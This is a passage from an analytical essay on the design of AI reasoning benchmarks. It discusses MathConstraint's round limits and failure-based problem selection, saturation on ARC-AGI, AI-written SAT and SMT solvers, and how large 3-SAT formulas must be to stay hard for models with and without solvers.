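| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 33.7% | 70.5% | 18.5% |

Cutting the limit from eight rounds to four lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by about 37 points and GPT-5.5's by about 18. The successful runs were mostly repeated attempts to write, debug and rerun a program.

These figures are lower bounds, as Pati and colleagues say, because the models could not plan for a round limit they did not know about. The last column shows how low the bounds can be. At four rounds, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 score lower than they did with no tools, even though a model that knew the limit could ignore the tools and answer directly.

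A smaller grading rule also affected the ranking. When a model never formally submitted an answer, the grading program searched the model's last message for one, which recovered 67 of GPT-5.5's answers. If all answers recovered this way had counted as wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 would have come first and GPT-5.5 third.

### Keeping only the problems that a model fails

MathConstraint stays hard by refreshing its problems. It generates new ones with harder parameters and keeps only those that at least one of six leading models (the first six in the paper's main table) fails.

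Such a rule lowers scores even if no model's ability changes. Suppose a builder generates 1,000 problems. All six models solve 500 of them every time, and each has an independent 60% chance of solving each of the rest, so every model scores 80%. The rule then removes the 500 easy problems, along with about 23 others that all six happened to solve (0.6^6 is about 4.7%). Each model has solved about 277 of the remaining 477 problems, so it now scores 58%. A seventh model with the same ability that wasn't used in the selection would score 60%. Of the 22-point drop, 20 points come from removing the easy problems and two from removing problems that all six models solved by luck.

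The rule could have had a large effect on MathConstraint. If it were applied to the easy set without making any problem harder, it would remove at most the 193 problems that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved, and all 193 only if the other five models solved them too. In that case, GPT-5.5 would score 55% on the remaining 73 problems, below its 66.9% on the hard set. The real overlap was surely smaller, but the rule alone can lower scores, so GPT-5.5's fall from 87.6% on the easy set to 66.9% doesn't by itself prove that the new parameters are harder.

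There is other evidence that the newer problems are harder. The median estimate of the search space rose from about 5 × 10^8 candidates to 5 × 10^18, and the median solver time rose more than twelvefold. Luck in the selection seems to have had little effect on the scores. The average for the six models used to select problems fell by about 38 points between the sets, while the average for four comparable models not used in the selection fell by about 40. But discarding problems that every model can solve would lower both groups' scores, so this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the harder parameters. Scores on all the generated problems, before any selection, would separate the two.

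A 3-SAT test builder who fixes 20 variables and 92 clauses in advance, and keeps every formula, avoids this problem. Anyone can generate more formulas from the same distribution, so a score of 60% will mean the same thing in two years. MathConstraint's hard set consists of problems that at least one of six models from spring 2026 failed, so refreshing it with other models will change what "hard" means. A builder who fixes the parameters in advance, however, may misjudge which problems are hard for models. A reasonable compromise is to use models' failures to choose the parameters, then generate new problems with those parameters and keep them all.

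### Saturation and the newest models

The newest models in the MathConstraint results date from April 2026. As of early December, nobody appears to have published results for later models, so we don't know how much of the hard set is still hard.

Systems have quickly reached high scores on other tests built to resist memorization. ARC-AGI-2 uses visual puzzles that a system has not seen before. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, and that four teams passed 85%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the newer, interactive ARC-AGI-3, though only with a special test setup. Models can still get better at a task when new problems prevent them from recalling answers.

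For decades, solver developers have seen benchmark problems become easier as solvers improve. The SAT Competition (2026) invites researchers to submit new benchmark problems along with their solvers, and notes that many problems that seemed out of reach a decade ago are now routine. MathConstraint's two sets are public and fixed between refreshes, which makes scores comparable but also lets the problems enter training data.

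### Solvers written by AI

Removing the solvers from the sandbox would do little to protect a test, because models can write their own. *LLM2SMT* (2026) described a coding agent that built an SMT solver with no human-written code. SMT solvers handle logic combined with a theory such as arithmetic. On one theory, the agent's solver solved nearly as many benchmark problems as the established solvers z3 and cvc5. Generating proofs was the hardest part and needed a lot of human guidance. Six months later, *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) reported an AI-written solver for linear arithmetic that beat opensmt, the winner of that track in the 2026 SMT competition.

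AI has also improved existing SAT solvers. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) had models rewrite selected rules inside a CDCL solver. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), agents rewrote whole programs. They started from five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, used only that year's problems as feedback, and produced solvers that outperformed the 2025 winners. The 2026 competition added its first AI track, in which an entry had to beat the best non-AI solver to win a prize, according to 机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026). A team led by Huawei won one of the track's categories.

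Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write separate solvers for 189 families of formulas. The agent saw 80% of the formulas in each family, and the researchers tested its solvers on the rest. Writing a solver took about an hour and a half and cost $37 on average. Including the time to check every answer, these solvers scored about five times better than the best of four competition winners, on a measure where an unsolved formula counts as twice the time limit.

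Many of the specialised solvers detected what problem a formula encoded and then used a better method for it. One detected that its formulas encoded placing rooks on a chessboard, and proved them unsatisfiable by counting rows. On a family of parity formulas, the speedup was about 323,000-fold, which is roughly the ratio if the usual solvers fail to finish within ten minutes and the specialised one takes four milliseconds. A test builder therefore can't assume that a family of formulas will stay hard just because ordinary solvers can't solve it quickly.

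Specialists can also depend on how a formula is written. In one family of colouring formulas, only one had renamed variables and reordered clauses, and it happened to fall in the test portion, so the specialist had not encountered such a version before. The specialist's score on the family was 10,000 times worse than the ordinary solver's. With that formula excluded, its score was 14 times better, not counting checking time.

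Random 3-SAT has no underlying structure, such as a chessboard, for specialists to exploit, so they would probably gain less there. This favours threshold formulas, although an ordinary solver is already fast enough at the sizes used in current tests.

### How far more variables can help

A test builder can always add variables, but a model without tools has to write out its search, which soon exceeds any output limit. Cocco and Monasson's estimate gives about 3,200 branching decisions for a typical unsatisfiable formula with 100 variables near the threshold. At 100 tokens per decision, even a model that never makes a mistake would need 320,000 tokens. With 160 variables, a typical search takes about 164,000 decisions, or 16.4 million tokens, which is more than the 14 million output tokens used by the Claude model that found Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm.

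Satisfiable formulas may need much less search, but larger ones are harder to read without error. A model that checks each clause correctly 99.9% of the time would verify a satisfying assignment without a mistake 73% of the time with 75 variables, but only 28% with 300.

A test without tools is therefore probably useful between about 20 and 100 variables, depending on the output limit. GPT-5 judged 79% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs correctly at 25 variables, so stronger models could still score higher. Above the useful range, a low score mostly reflects the token limit or reading errors.

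If a model can run a solver, the test stays hard only if the formula is slow for the solver. Judging by kcnfs's times, a typical threshold formula needs about 425 variables to take 60 seconds, the longest call that MathConstraint allowed. A formula that size has about 1,800 clauses and 5,400 literals. Copying it into a program could take 16,000 tokens if each literal, with its sign and separator, takes three. The tester could supply the formula as a file instead, but then the model has little to do except start the solver.

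Satisfiable formulas of that size would still be easy for WalkSAT. Only the unsatisfiable ones would be hard, and a model can guess that a formula is unsatisfiable. The tester can prevent this by requiring a proof. Modern solvers can produce one, and Green and colleagues used formally verified programs to check every proof their specialists produced.

The builder also needs a solver to label the formulas. At 550 variables, kcnfs took more than an hour on a typical formula, so labeling a formula too hard for a model's solver takes the builder nearly as much computation as solving it would take the model. Planting a solution avoids that computation. WalkSAT failed on Jia and colleagues' deceptive planted formulas at only 200 variables, but a complete solver would probably still solve formulas of that size easily. Planted formulas would therefore have to be much larger to stay hard for a model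 that can choose among solvers.
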